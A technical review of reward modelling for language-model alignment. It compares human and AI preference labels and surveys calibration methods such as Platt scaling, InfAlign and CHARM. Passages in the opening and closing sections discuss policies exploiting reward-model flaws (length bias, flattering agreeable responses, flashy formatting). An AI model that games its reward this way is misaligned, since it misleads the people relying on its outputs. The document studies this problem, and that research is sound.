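The theory behind the method assumes that similar responses deserve similar rewards, which is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. According to the paper, the method may also favour false high scores that stay high when the response changes slightly. A rater's preference for long answers could produce such scores, since adding or removing one sentence changes the score only slightly. The users who rewarded an agreeable GPT-4o would probably also have rewarded slightly reworded versions of its responses.

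The right γ depends on the scale of the scores as well. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the squared gradient by a hundred, so γ must fall to a tenth to keep the same balance. (The GRPO variant in these experiments doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so it doesn't cancel the change of scale.)

### KL limits and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Gradient regularisation has worked better with LLM judges, which suggests that simply limiting the policy's distance from its starting point isn't always the best choice.

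AlpacaFarm shows how much these settings can change with the source. After tuning, Dubois and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, so copying either weight to the other source would have been a mistake. The tenfold difference doesn't measure how reliable the two sources were, because the best weight also depends, as the team notes, on the scale of the reward model's scores and on when training stops.

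Normalising the scores removes the problem of scale, but it doesn't show how far the policy can safely move, which depends on where the new source makes mistakes. How large n can safely be in best-of-n sampling also depends on those mistakes. Dubois and colleagues found that the best n was around 16, even though results in their noise-free simulations kept improving up to 1,024.

The proxy reward keeps rising after the target reward has started to fall, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training. Finding the right stopping point requires judgements from the target group at several stages of training. In AlpacaFarm, PPO performed best after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run. Having crowdworkers judge one model on 805 instructions cost $242, so checking ten stages would have cost $2,420, about 80% of the $3,000 the team paid for all the human training labels.

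Developers can reduce that cost by choosing which responses people see. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) send people the responses on which the reward model and the original policy differ most, such as a high-scoring response that the original policy would almost never give. The method would have been less useful against the bias in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, because the policy already produced the biased responses often and the reward model scored them highly.

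## Experiments that train on human labels and on AI labels

The most direct way to find out whether AI labels can replace human ones is to train one policy on each and ask people which they prefer. Everything else, including the prompts, responses, number of labels, training algorithm and starting model, has to be the same so that any difference comes from the labels. The final judges should be people from the target group. If the model that supplied one set of labels also picks the winner, a policy can win by matching that model's quirks.

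The human and AI labels also have to be in the same format. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both ratings and rankings for the same pairs of responses, and the two disagreed on 60% of comparisons, for human and AI annotators alike. A study that compared human rankings with AI ratings would therefore be changing both the source and the format of the labels.

Training on equal numbers of human and AI labels isolates the effect of the source. A team with a fixed budget would instead compare them at equal cost, which would favour AI labels more, because one human label currently costs as much as about a hundred AI labels.

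### The 2023 comparison of RLAIF and RLHF

Lee and colleagues ran the first large experiment comparing human and AI labels. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already mixed the two, but had not compared them. Lee and colleagues used existing datasets of human preferences, with about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and over 40,000 comparisons each for helpful and harmless dialogue. PaLM 2 L, a large Google language model, labelled the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a much smaller language model, PaLM 2 XS, against each reward model.

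Three human evaluators ranked each set of responses. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy in each pair, before and after a correction for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels vs starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
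| AI labels vs human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The uncorrected differences between the two kinds of label weren't statistically significant. But the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points, because a gap between 71% and 68% in a related test from the same study also fell short of significance (p = 0.07).

Both trained policies wrote summaries nearly a quarter longer than the starting model's, and people may have preferred them for their length. To correct for this, the team fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, and used its prediction for equal lengths. For summaries, the correction removed more than half of each policy's advantage over the starting model, but it changed the comparison between the two kinds of label much less. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a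 meaningful improvement after the correction.

For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged each response separately. They rated 64% of the starting model's responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. A model could score 100% by refusing every request, so these figures show that training on AI labels produced fewer harmful responses, but not that it produced a better assistant.

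The AI labels also depended on human labels. The team compared prompts for the labelling model by checking its answers against 3,000 to 4,000 human preferences per task. On summaries, agreement ranged from 69.8% to 78.0% depending on the prompt. A team with no human labels for its task would have to guess which prompt to use. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) makes this dependence part of its method by training a weak language model on labelled data, then using it to label a larger unlabelled set.

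Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve summaries. The policy trained on both won 71% of comparisons with the starting model, and the policy trained on human labels alone won 74%, a difference that wasn't significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that other combinations might work better, such as using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human preferences on the new policy's responses.

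### Removing the reward model

Direct RLAIF drops the reward model and uses the language model's average grade as the reward. If the language model assigns a probability of 20% to a grade of 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the average is 7.1, which becomes a reward of 0.36 on the scale from −1 to 1. Another response whose most likely grade is also 7 but whose average is 7.4 would earn 0.42, so the method can distinguish between the two.

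The grader has to run on every response during training, so Lee and colleagues used the small PaLM 2 XS to limit computation. They compared this direct version with ordinary RLAIF using labels from the same model. On summaries, the direct version beat the starting model 74% of the time, and the ordinary version beat it 68% of the time. When people compared the two versions with each other, they preferred the direct one 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length.

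The researchers suggest two reasons for the improvement. The policy learns from the grader's judgements rather than a reward model's imitation of them, and there is no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. The change in label format may also account for some of the gain. When PaLM 2 XS compared two summaries, it chose the same position in 56% of cases after the team swapped their order. Grading one response at a time avoids this position bias.

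In the helpful dialogue experiment, the same model served as the grader and the starting policy, yet people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by human standards using only its own grades. The experiment had no matching condition in which people graded every response during training, so it doesn't show whether direct human grades would have worked better.

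### Crowd and synthetic labels in control tasks

Lee and colleagues reported human judgements of each policy only once, after training. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked performance throughout training. However, their policies controlled a simulated two-legged walker rather than generating text, and had to learn to make it stand, walk or run from comparisons of short clips of its behaviour.

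The synthetic labels came from each task's hand-written reward function, not a language model. The synthetic labeller always preferred the clip with the higher total reward. The human label was the majority vote of 50 people, who could also call a tie. Each policy received ten rounds of 100 labels, the last at step 190,000 of 500,000.

The researchers scored every policy by the hand-written reward, as a fraction of what a policy trained directly on that reward achieved. This scoring favours the synthetic labels, because the same reward produced them.

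| Task | Agreement in first round | After one round: crowd | After one round: synthetic | After last round: crowd | After last round: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Only the first round is a fair comparison, because in later rounds each policy's behaviour determined which clips its labellers saw. In the first round, the crowd's labels gave better results on all three tasks, even under a scoring rule that favoured the formula's labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. Early clips show mostly random movement, and people often saw no difference between two clips, while the formula always ranked one higher.

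High agreement between the human and AI labels wasn't necessary for similar performance. The labels agreed least on running, where the gap in performance was smallest, and most on walking, where it was largest. Three tasks are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that the agreement rate alone is a poor guide to how well the trained policy will perform.

In the full runs, the policies performed almost identically until the last round of labels. The policies trained on synthetic labels then pulled ahead, most of all on standing, even though the crowd's labels had become more consistent. Agreement among the participants, measured by Fleiss's kappa, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. In a separate test on first-round labels, training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave a lower score for walking (0.56) than training on a random selection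 (0.87).

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. Another explanation is that people may have a different idea of good standing from the scoring formula's. The crowd never judged the final policies, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations. The gap opened during 310,000 steps of training against a reward model that received no new labels, and an experiment that stopped at step 190,000 would have shown the two sources to be equal.

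### How much credit the AI labels deserve

AlpacaFarm also had people judge the trained policies, and PPO with human labels scored five percentage points higher than PPO with GPT-4's labels. With 805 instructions per policy, that difference is about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. Still, it is evidence against treating Lee and colleagues' result as a general rule.

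In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) question whether the gains from RLAIF come from the AI labels at all. Many open models first learn to imitate responses written by GPT-3.5, then train on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step might help only because GPT-3.5 was a weak teacher in the first.

To test this, they compared two ways of using GPT-4. In the RLAIF version, a model imitated GPT-3.5's responses on 10% of the prompts and then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. In the other, the model imitated GPT-4's responses on all the prompts. RLAIF usually did substantially better than imitating GPT-3.5, by more than ten percentage points in some cases. But imitating GPT-4 matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When they also used GPT-4's responses in the first step of RLAIF, the preference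 step added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

The evaluation should have favoured RLAIF, because the model that supplied the preferences also judged the final responses, using the same prompt. This makes the lack of improvement more convincing, but no person judged any of the policies.

The researchers illustrate one possible cause with a simulation of 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses are centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own responses can move it towards the best of them, but those are still mostly worse than the teacher's, so imitating the teacher works better even when the preference labels are perfect. Preference training could still make the student better than its teacher if the student sometimes produced responses above the 80th percentile.

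The base model also affected win rates more than the origin of the responses did. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons when trained on preferences between its own responses, and 68.5% when trained on preferences between Llama 7B's responses. Llama 7B won less than 48% with either set.

The study used no human preference labels, so it doesn't show that human labels are better than AI labels. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying its conclusion to RLHF. People who write many demonstrations may not put much effort into each one, but they can still recognise a better answer, so human preferences can add something that human demonstrations lack.

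A similar mismatch may have inflated the gains in Lee and colleagues' summary experiment. The starting model had learned from the summaries in the Reddit dataset, and evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the dataset's 79% of the time and the RLHF policy's 80% of the time. With so much room for improvement, labels of different quality might both produce large gains. A stronger test would be to first train the starting model to imitate PaLM 2 L's summaries, then check whether either kind of label still helped.

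### Which measure predicts the trained policy's quality

Training and evaluating a policy for every candidate source is expensive, so developers usually measure pairwise accuracy instead, which is the share of human preferences that a source predicts correctly. Lee and colleagues' results on summaries show that this measure can be unreliable.

| Source of labels | Labels' agreement with people | Reward model's accuracy | Wins against starting model |
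|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 79.3% | 73% |
| PaLM 2 L, basic prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67–71% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |

The detailed prompt has two win rates because it appeared in two evaluations. The basic prompt produced a more accurate reward model than the detailed prompt, but when people compared the resulting policies, they preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. The small labeller agreed with people far less often than the large one, but its policy did almost as well.

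In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models score the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. The prompts, responses, algorithm and starting model were the same, so only the reward model varied.

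The best policy scored 1,216 on the site's scale and the starting model scored 1,178, a gap that corresponds to the best policy winning about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

The team then checked which measures in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, would have predicted these scores:

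- **Accuracy on individual human preferences** was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.77.
- **Correlation between rankings of whole models** was almost useless. The team used each reward model to rank 20 chat models and compared the ranking with people's. A reward model can get such averages right while mislabelling many individual pairs, and DPO learns from the pairs.
- **Separating correct from incorrect answers to the same prompt** also had some predictive value. The team drew 32 responses per prompt from one model, rescaled the scores within each prompt, and calculated roughly how often a correct answer outscored an incorrect one. This predicted the votes better than the quality of the answer that best-of-32 selected.

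A reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. A reward source that is 70% accurate on all prompts may therefore be safer than one that is 85% accurate on most prompts but 50% accurate on mathematics.

These correlations come from only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.77 has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also tried many combinations of measure and category, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck. All the policies used DPO and the same starting model, and the researchers caution that other algorithms may need different qualities in a reward model. RewardBench, an older benchmark based on accuracy, correlated negatively with the votes, so the choice of test pairs also matters.

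Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts downstream results depends on how the reward model is used. When they used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following, accuracy on their benchmark correlated with the results at 0.87. When they trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, accuracy mattered only at the low end, and reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality.

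Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly with PPO because they came from a different line of models than the policy. For example, a reward model built on Llama Instruct matched poorly with a policy built on Tulu, although both descend from the same base model. Performance also fell when the reward model had learned from different prompts than PPO used. The team measured quality with benchmarks rather than human raters, but the finding also applies to comparisons of label sources. If researchers compare their own reward model, trained on human labels, with one from elsewhere trained on AI labels, the difference in lineage could determine which does better.

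Malik and colleagues cite Razin and others (2025), who found that training depends not only on how a reward model ranks the policy's responses to a prompt but also on how much its scores vary across them.

Pairwise accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to choose a source for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning it only rules out bad sources. Choosing among the rest requires testing them on the policy's own responses, which change during training. Preference Proxy Evaluations and RewardBench 2 both use fixed responses from several models, so neither can detect errors that appear only as a particular policy changes.

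### How far equal win rates support substitution

The case for replacing human labels with AI labels still depends heavily on one study. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. That study is good evidence that PaLM 2 L's labels could replace human ones for short summaries and helpful dialogue, at the amount of training the team used. It doesn't show that the two kinds of labels work equally well on all three of its tasks, because the harmless rates differed by 12 percentage points.

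AI labels may work less well on other tasks. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with people 78% of the time, and an earlier study had found that people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the team tested PaLM 2 L only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. Still, a task where the AI labeller agrees with people much less often than people agree with each other would need its own experiment.

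An average win rate can also hide differences between prompts or raters. Suppose people prefer the AI-trained policy 70% of the time on short posts and 30% of the time on long ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall win rate is 50%, but switching to AI labels would make the summaries of long posts worse. The same can happen when one group of raters prefers the AI-trained policy and another prefers the human-trained one. A team that mainly serves the second group would need that group's win rate.

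Equal win rates are least informative about stronger optimisation. Lee and colleagues chose each final policy from four high-reward checkpoints, using a language model's verdicts and their own reading of a dozen examples. This selection helped them find a good stopping point for both policies, and the study doesn't show what would have happened with further training. In the walker experiments, the policies trained on the two reward sources looked equal for 190,000 steps before they diverged. A team that plans to train for longer, or to apply best-of-n to the finished policy, would need people to compare the policies again under those conditions.

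## Calibrating scores to human judgement

If a reward model scores one response 2 points higher than another, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. If they choose it only 70% of the time, the reward model has the order right but is overconfident. The overconfidence doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, but a team that relied on the 88% to decide which comparisons need human review would review too few.

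Accuracy depends only on which response the source scores higher. Probability calibration is a separate property. It means that, across all pairs where the source gives the favoured response a 70% probability, people choose that response 70% of the time. Rank calibration is the step in quantile-based training that turns scores into quantiles, and it involves no human judgements.

A source can be accurate without having calibrated probabilities, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer the same response. A source that always picks that response with a stated probability of 99% has the best possible ordering, but it is overconfident by 29 points. Another source gives the longer response a probability of 52% in every pair. If people choose the longer response 52% of the time, this source is perfectly calibrated, but it is nearly useless for ranking because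 it picks the majority's favourite in only 55% of pairs.

Researchers usually measure probability calibration with the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) defines for preferences. They group the predictions into bins, take the gap between the stated and observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The error is 29 points for the overconfident source and 0 for the one that picks longer responses.

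Accuracy and calibration tend to improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three models on RewardBench. The least accurate was right 69.6% of the time and had a calibration error of 26.7 points, while the most accurate was right 90.9% of the time and had an error of 5.2 points. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation among reward models was strong but imperfect, so a team that needs reliable probabilities has to measure calibration separately.

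### Scores without a common zero

Only differences between scores can be calibrated against human preferences. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the response. Adding it to every score for that prompt gives

σ( [r(A) + c(x)] − [r(B) + c(x)] ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ).

The constant cancels, so comparisons provide no information about c(x), and its value depends on accidents of training such as the network's starting weights.

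Suppose the two answers to the train question score 1.8 and 0.6, and two poems written for another prompt score −3.1 and −3.9. This doesn't show that the poems are worse. Adding 5 to both poems' scores would put the higher-scoring poem above both answers about the train, and the reward model would still predict the same human choices, because nobody compared a poem with an answer about a train.

Interpreting a single score requires another kind of label, such as pass or fail, or a comparison with a fixed reference response for each prompt.

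### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for a different kind of classifier, fits a curve with two parameters to a set of human labels. For comparisons it takes the form

P(people prefer A) = σ(a · d + b), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Normally b should be zero, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of d and must change the probability from p to 1 − p. If the judge favours whichever response comes first, b has to be non-zero.

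In the opening example, d is 2 and people prefer the higher-scoring response 70% of the time. The corrected difference must therefore be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which makes a = 0.85/2 ≈ 0.42. A real fit would use labelled pairs with many values of d and choose the a that makes the observed human choices most probable. With a = 0.42, a difference of 1 implies that people prefer the higher-scoring response 60% of the time, instead of the uncorrected 73%, and a difference of 4 implies 84% instead of 98%.

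The same method works for an LLM judge that states a probability p, once the team converts p into a difference, log(p/(1 − p)). Such judges often need calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes the confidence that language models state in words as notoriously poorly calibrated.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve, only that the probability never falls as the score difference grows. Suppose people agree with the reward model on 55% of pairs with score differences between 0 and 1, and on 68%, 64% and 80% of pairs in the next three intervals. The drop from 68% to 64% violates this constraint, so the method merges those two intervals and, if they hold equal numbers of pairs, assigns 66% to both.

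Isotonic regression's flexibility requires more labels, and the corrected probabilities may no longer correspond to any set of rewards. Suppose A scores 1 point more than B, and B scores 1 point more than C. Isotonic regression could assign a preference probability of 60% to differences of 1 point and 90% to differences of 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two steps of 60% combine to only 69%, so no scores for A, B and C would reproduce all three probabilities. Platt scaling with b = 0 avoids this because it just multiplies every reward by a.

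Neither method can correct a wrong ordering, because both preserve the order of the scores. If the reward model scores a bad response 2 points above a good one, it gives the bad response an 88% chance of being preferred, and Platt scaling only lowers that to 70%. The order changes only if the fitted *a* is negative, which reverses every preference.

A single multiplier also fails to correct errors that differ by prompt type. When two responses' scores differ by 2, people might agree with the reward model on 90% of factual questions and 50% of requests for stories. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 70%, so a multiplier of 0.42 matches the average but is 20 points off for both types. The right multipliers would be 1.1 for factual questions and 0 for stories, and finding them requires human labels for each type. Thies and colleagues describe the same problem in weather forecasts,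 where a stated 30% chance of rain can be right on average even if it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in another.

A judge that is calibrated on average can still bias a reward model trained on its labels. Suppose that, among pairs where the judge states 70%, people agree with it 60% of the time when it favours the longer response and 80% of the time when it favours the shorter one. If it favours each equally often, the judge is calibrated at 70%, but a reward model fitted to its probabilities won't learn that people prefer brevity. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) argues more generally that the effect on the fitted reward depends on whether the judge's errors correlate with features of the responses, and that conventional calibration doesn't rule out such a correlation.

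### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential experiment, used a language model's preference probabilities as training labels for harmlessness. This feedback model answered multiple-choice questions about which of two responses better fitted a written principle. People still provided the helpfulness labels.

*Constitutional AI* describes a version of the feedback model that wrote out its reasoning before it answered. On 438 test comparisons, this chain of thought significantly improved the accuracy of the larger models. However, the reasoning usually named the preferred response, so the probability of the final answer was close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. The researchers got better results by clamping these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that a label of 99% became 60%.

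For a single pair with label p, the reward model's loss is lowest when the score difference is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for a label of 99% and 0.41 for a label of 60%. Clamping therefore stops any one comparison from pushing two scores far apart.

Clamping doesn't calibrate the labels, though, because it doesn't compare them with human choices. If the feedback model is right 80% of the time, its clamped labels are underconfident. Clamping also discards information, since 65% and 99% both become 60%. An alternative is to sample the reasoning several times and average the results, so that four answers for A and one for B give A a label of about 80%. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five samples gave a further small gain in accuracy on the test comparisons.

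### Rank calibration in InfAlign

Rank calibration gets rid of c(x) without any human labels. The procedure in *InfAlign* has four steps:

1. For each training prompt, draw K responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. When the policy produces a new response to that prompt, score it with the same reward model.
3. Replace its score by the fraction of the K reference responses that it beats, counting each tie as half.
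4. Train the policy on these fractions with PPO and the usual KL penalty.

If five reference responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4, a new response that scores 0.9 beats two and ties with two. Each tie counts as half, so its reward is (2 + 1)/5 = 0.6. The researchers used 100 reference responses per prompt. By their error bound, there is a 95% probability that the estimated quantiles for a prompt are all within 0.14 of the true ones. Halving that bound would take four times as many responses. They estimate that the calibration step took about 29% of total training time.

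To show why the step is needed, they took a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored 100 reference responses to each of 10 random prompts, and plotted each response's score against its rank. By their definition, a perfectly calibrated model would put every point on a diagonal line. For most prompts, the points deviated significantly from that line, by amounts that varied by prompt.

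The researchers conclude that reward models are typically miscalibrated, but their test doesn't measure whether scores agree with human choices. A reward model could predict preferences perfectly and still fail, because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require evenly spread scores, and a model that ranked every response backwards could pass. The useful result is the variation between prompts, which means that no single curve could convert raw scores into quantiles for all ten.

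Policies trained on the quantiles achieved better trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence than the alternatives for helpful and harmless dialogue, and similar trade-offs for summaries. A larger language model, PaLM 2 M, rather than people, picked the winners. It had agreed with human preferences 76% to 78% of the time on the three datasets.

Another experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers added "Sure" to the start of the preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, then tested the reward models on pairs where the rejected response began with "Sure" instead. The calibrated reward model was more accurate than the uncalibrated one. But exact rank calibration never changes which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. If accuracy means picking the better of two such responses, the gain must come from some other difference between the models.

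Turning scores into quantiles discards the size of the gaps between them. Suppose one prompt asks for a synonym and all 100 reference responses are about equally good, while another asks for a drug dose and half the responses are dangerous. Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle raises the score by half a point in both cases. Quantiles also don't measure absolute quality. If every reference response to a mathematics problem is wrong, the most convincing wrong answer still scores close to 1. And once a response beats all 100 reference responses, improving it further doesn't raise its score.

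InfAlign can stretch the quantiles again before training. For a policy intended for best-of-4 sampling, it applied an exponential function that puts most of the reward on the top ranks, which raised win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries. The function is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't restore the original gaps between scores.

### Correcting for length

Neither Platt scaling nor rank calibration changes which response wins, so correcting a bias requires additional information about the responses. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use their length. They assume that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length:

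r(y) = true quality(y) + bonus(length of y).

To estimate the bonus, they take a large set of scored responses and fit a smooth curve that predicts the reward from the length, giving most weight to responses of similar length. They then subtract the prediction from each response's score. Suppose a response of 200 characters scores 1.0 and one of 800 characters scores 1.6. If typical scores for those lengths are 0.7 and 1.5, the corrected scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

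The correction takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses and requires no retraining. Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The best version, which also included a fixed penalty per character, raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. Four reward models (five without the penalty) lost accuracy, by about one point at most.

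The fixed penalty was much less reliable by itself. When the researchers used reward models to rank 184 language models, the same penalty had no effect on one reward model's ranking and made another's worse, because the reward models score on different scales.

They also trained policies with DPO on preferences from the corrected rewards. Compared with using uncorrected rewards, this raised win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama-based policies and 7 for Gemma-based ones. GPT-4 picked the winners, and the win rates were themselves corrected for length, so this test favoured the method.

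The correction uses no human labels and assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. That assumption is often false. Someone who asks how to calculate a journey time may want to see the working, in which case the better answer is longer. The method would treat all of the AlpacaFarm crowdworkers' preference for longer responses as bias, including any part that came from better content.

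The lack of a common zero could cause another error. The curve pools responses to different prompts, so if prompts that call for long answers happen to have a high c(x), the method will wrongly count this as a bonus for length.

### CHARM and the scores of Chatbot Arena

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, do use human judgements, in the form of Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. These ratings, which come from users' votes, predict how often one model should beat another:

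expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

The team compared these predictions with the scores of five reward models. The scores mostly rose with the ratings, but some language models received far higher scores than users' votes justified. The clearest case was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 trained with preference optimisation.

CHARM adds an offset Δ to all of the overvalued model's scores, so that its average predicted win rate matches the one implied by its rating. For example, a model rated 70 points below its opponent should win 40% of the time. If the reward model scores its responses 1.1 higher than the opponent's in every pair, the predicted win rate is 75%, and an offset of about −1.5 lowers it to 40%. The offset applies to only one of the two responses, so it doesn't cancel as c(x) does.

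The team then relabelled responses to 20,000 prompts with the corrected scores and trained each reward model further on the new labels. As a control, they trained a copy of each model in the same way on uncorrected labels. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test in which the better and worse responses differ only subtly. The mismatch is the gap between the reward model's win rate for the overvalued model and the expected win rate, divided by the expected win rate or loss rate, whichever is larger.

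| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | Uncorrected labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.64 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| FsfairX | 0.55 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| GRM | 0.51 | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BTRM | 0.16 | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

The reward model with the largest mismatch gained most, and the one with the smallest got slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that well-aligned models don't need the correction. The control results suggest a slightly different reading, because extra training alone accounted for all of Mistral's gain and about half of GRM's, and BTRM did a little better with corrected labels than with uncorrected ones.

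The correction also helped a policy. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and tested how well it followed instructions. By the most lenient measure, its score rose from 72.1% to 74.5% with the corrected Skywork model, but only to 72.3% with the original.

A single offset is crude because it lowers the score of every response from the overvalued model, including the good ones, and so penalizes any style that model tends to use. Before correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones. Afterwards, they appeared 0.6 times as often, and the preference for bold text also reversed. Nobody checked whether users dislike emojis, so the method may have replaced one bias with its opposite.

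The mismatch also varied by prompt type, from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Calculating a separate offset for each of the six prompt types raised Skywork's accuracy by a further 0.9 points.

### Whose judgement is the standard

The correct probability depends on the human standard. Suppose 70% of the target group prefer response A. If the standard is one randomly chosen rater, the correct probability for A is 70%. If it is the majority vote of five independent raters, A wins 84% of the time, and with hundreds of raters A almost always wins. The reward model's original prediction of 88% is too high by the first standard, nearly right by the second and too low by the third. With the same reward model and the same human opinions, the multiplier would be 0.42 for single raters and 0.82 for panels of five.

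Experts may also disagree with the crowd about which response is better. If most of the crowd prefers A but only 40% of doctors do, no positive multiplier can fit both groups, and the team has to decide which group's judgement to use.

The calibration methods above use different standards. CHARM uses the average vote of Chatbot Arena's users, who choose their own prompts and may have little in common with, for example, a hospital's patients. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues wrote and ranked the 438 test comparisons themselves, while crowdworkers judged the final policies. The researchers also chose the principles, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

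### Disagreement and uncertainty

A judge's stated probability of 0.6 can mean either that 60% of people prefer A or that the judge is 60% sure everyone prefers A. With one human label per pair, the two cases look identical. In both, people choose A 60% of the time across many such pairs, so the judge is perfectly calibrated.

A second human label for each pair distinguishes disagreement between people from the judge's uncertainty. If people are split 60 to 40, two raters agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If everyone prefers the same response and the judge can't predict which, two raters always agree. A better judge or a few human labels would resolve the judge's uncertainty, but a split between people would remain, and the designers would have to decide how to treat it. Thies and colleagues mention one approach, by Halpern and others (2025), who train a set of reward models whose predictions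 together match the distribution of annotators' preferences.

Even a correct probability doesn't show how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer a brief answer, by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 30% strongly prefer a detailed one, by 4 points. The brief answer wins about 52% of comparisons, so a reward model that can't tell the groups apart scores it higher. Averaged over users, though, the detailed answer is better by 0.5 points. Siththaranjan and others proved more generally that when preferences depend on something the learner can't observe, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of winning rather than by their average value to people. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) extends this result.

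### Calibration after the policy changes

A reward model is calibrated for a particular distribution of responses, and training the policy changes that distribution. For example, consider all the pairs where a calibrated reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 70% of the time. At first, 10% of the higher-scoring responses score higher because of flashy formatting, and people prefer those only 34% of the time. They prefer the rest 74% of the time, so the overall rate is 70%, as predicted. If training then raises the share of flashy responses to 60%, people prefer the higher-scoring response in only 50% of these pairs, while the unchanged reward model still predicts 70%.

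The CHARM study gives indirect evidence of this. The models that its reward models overvalued had all been trained with preference optimisation, the kind of training reward models are used for. Of the 228 models the team scored, the top 60 included many small preference-optimised ones, mostly with around 7 billion parameters. But the study compared finished models, so it doesn't show how quickly calibration decays during a single training run.

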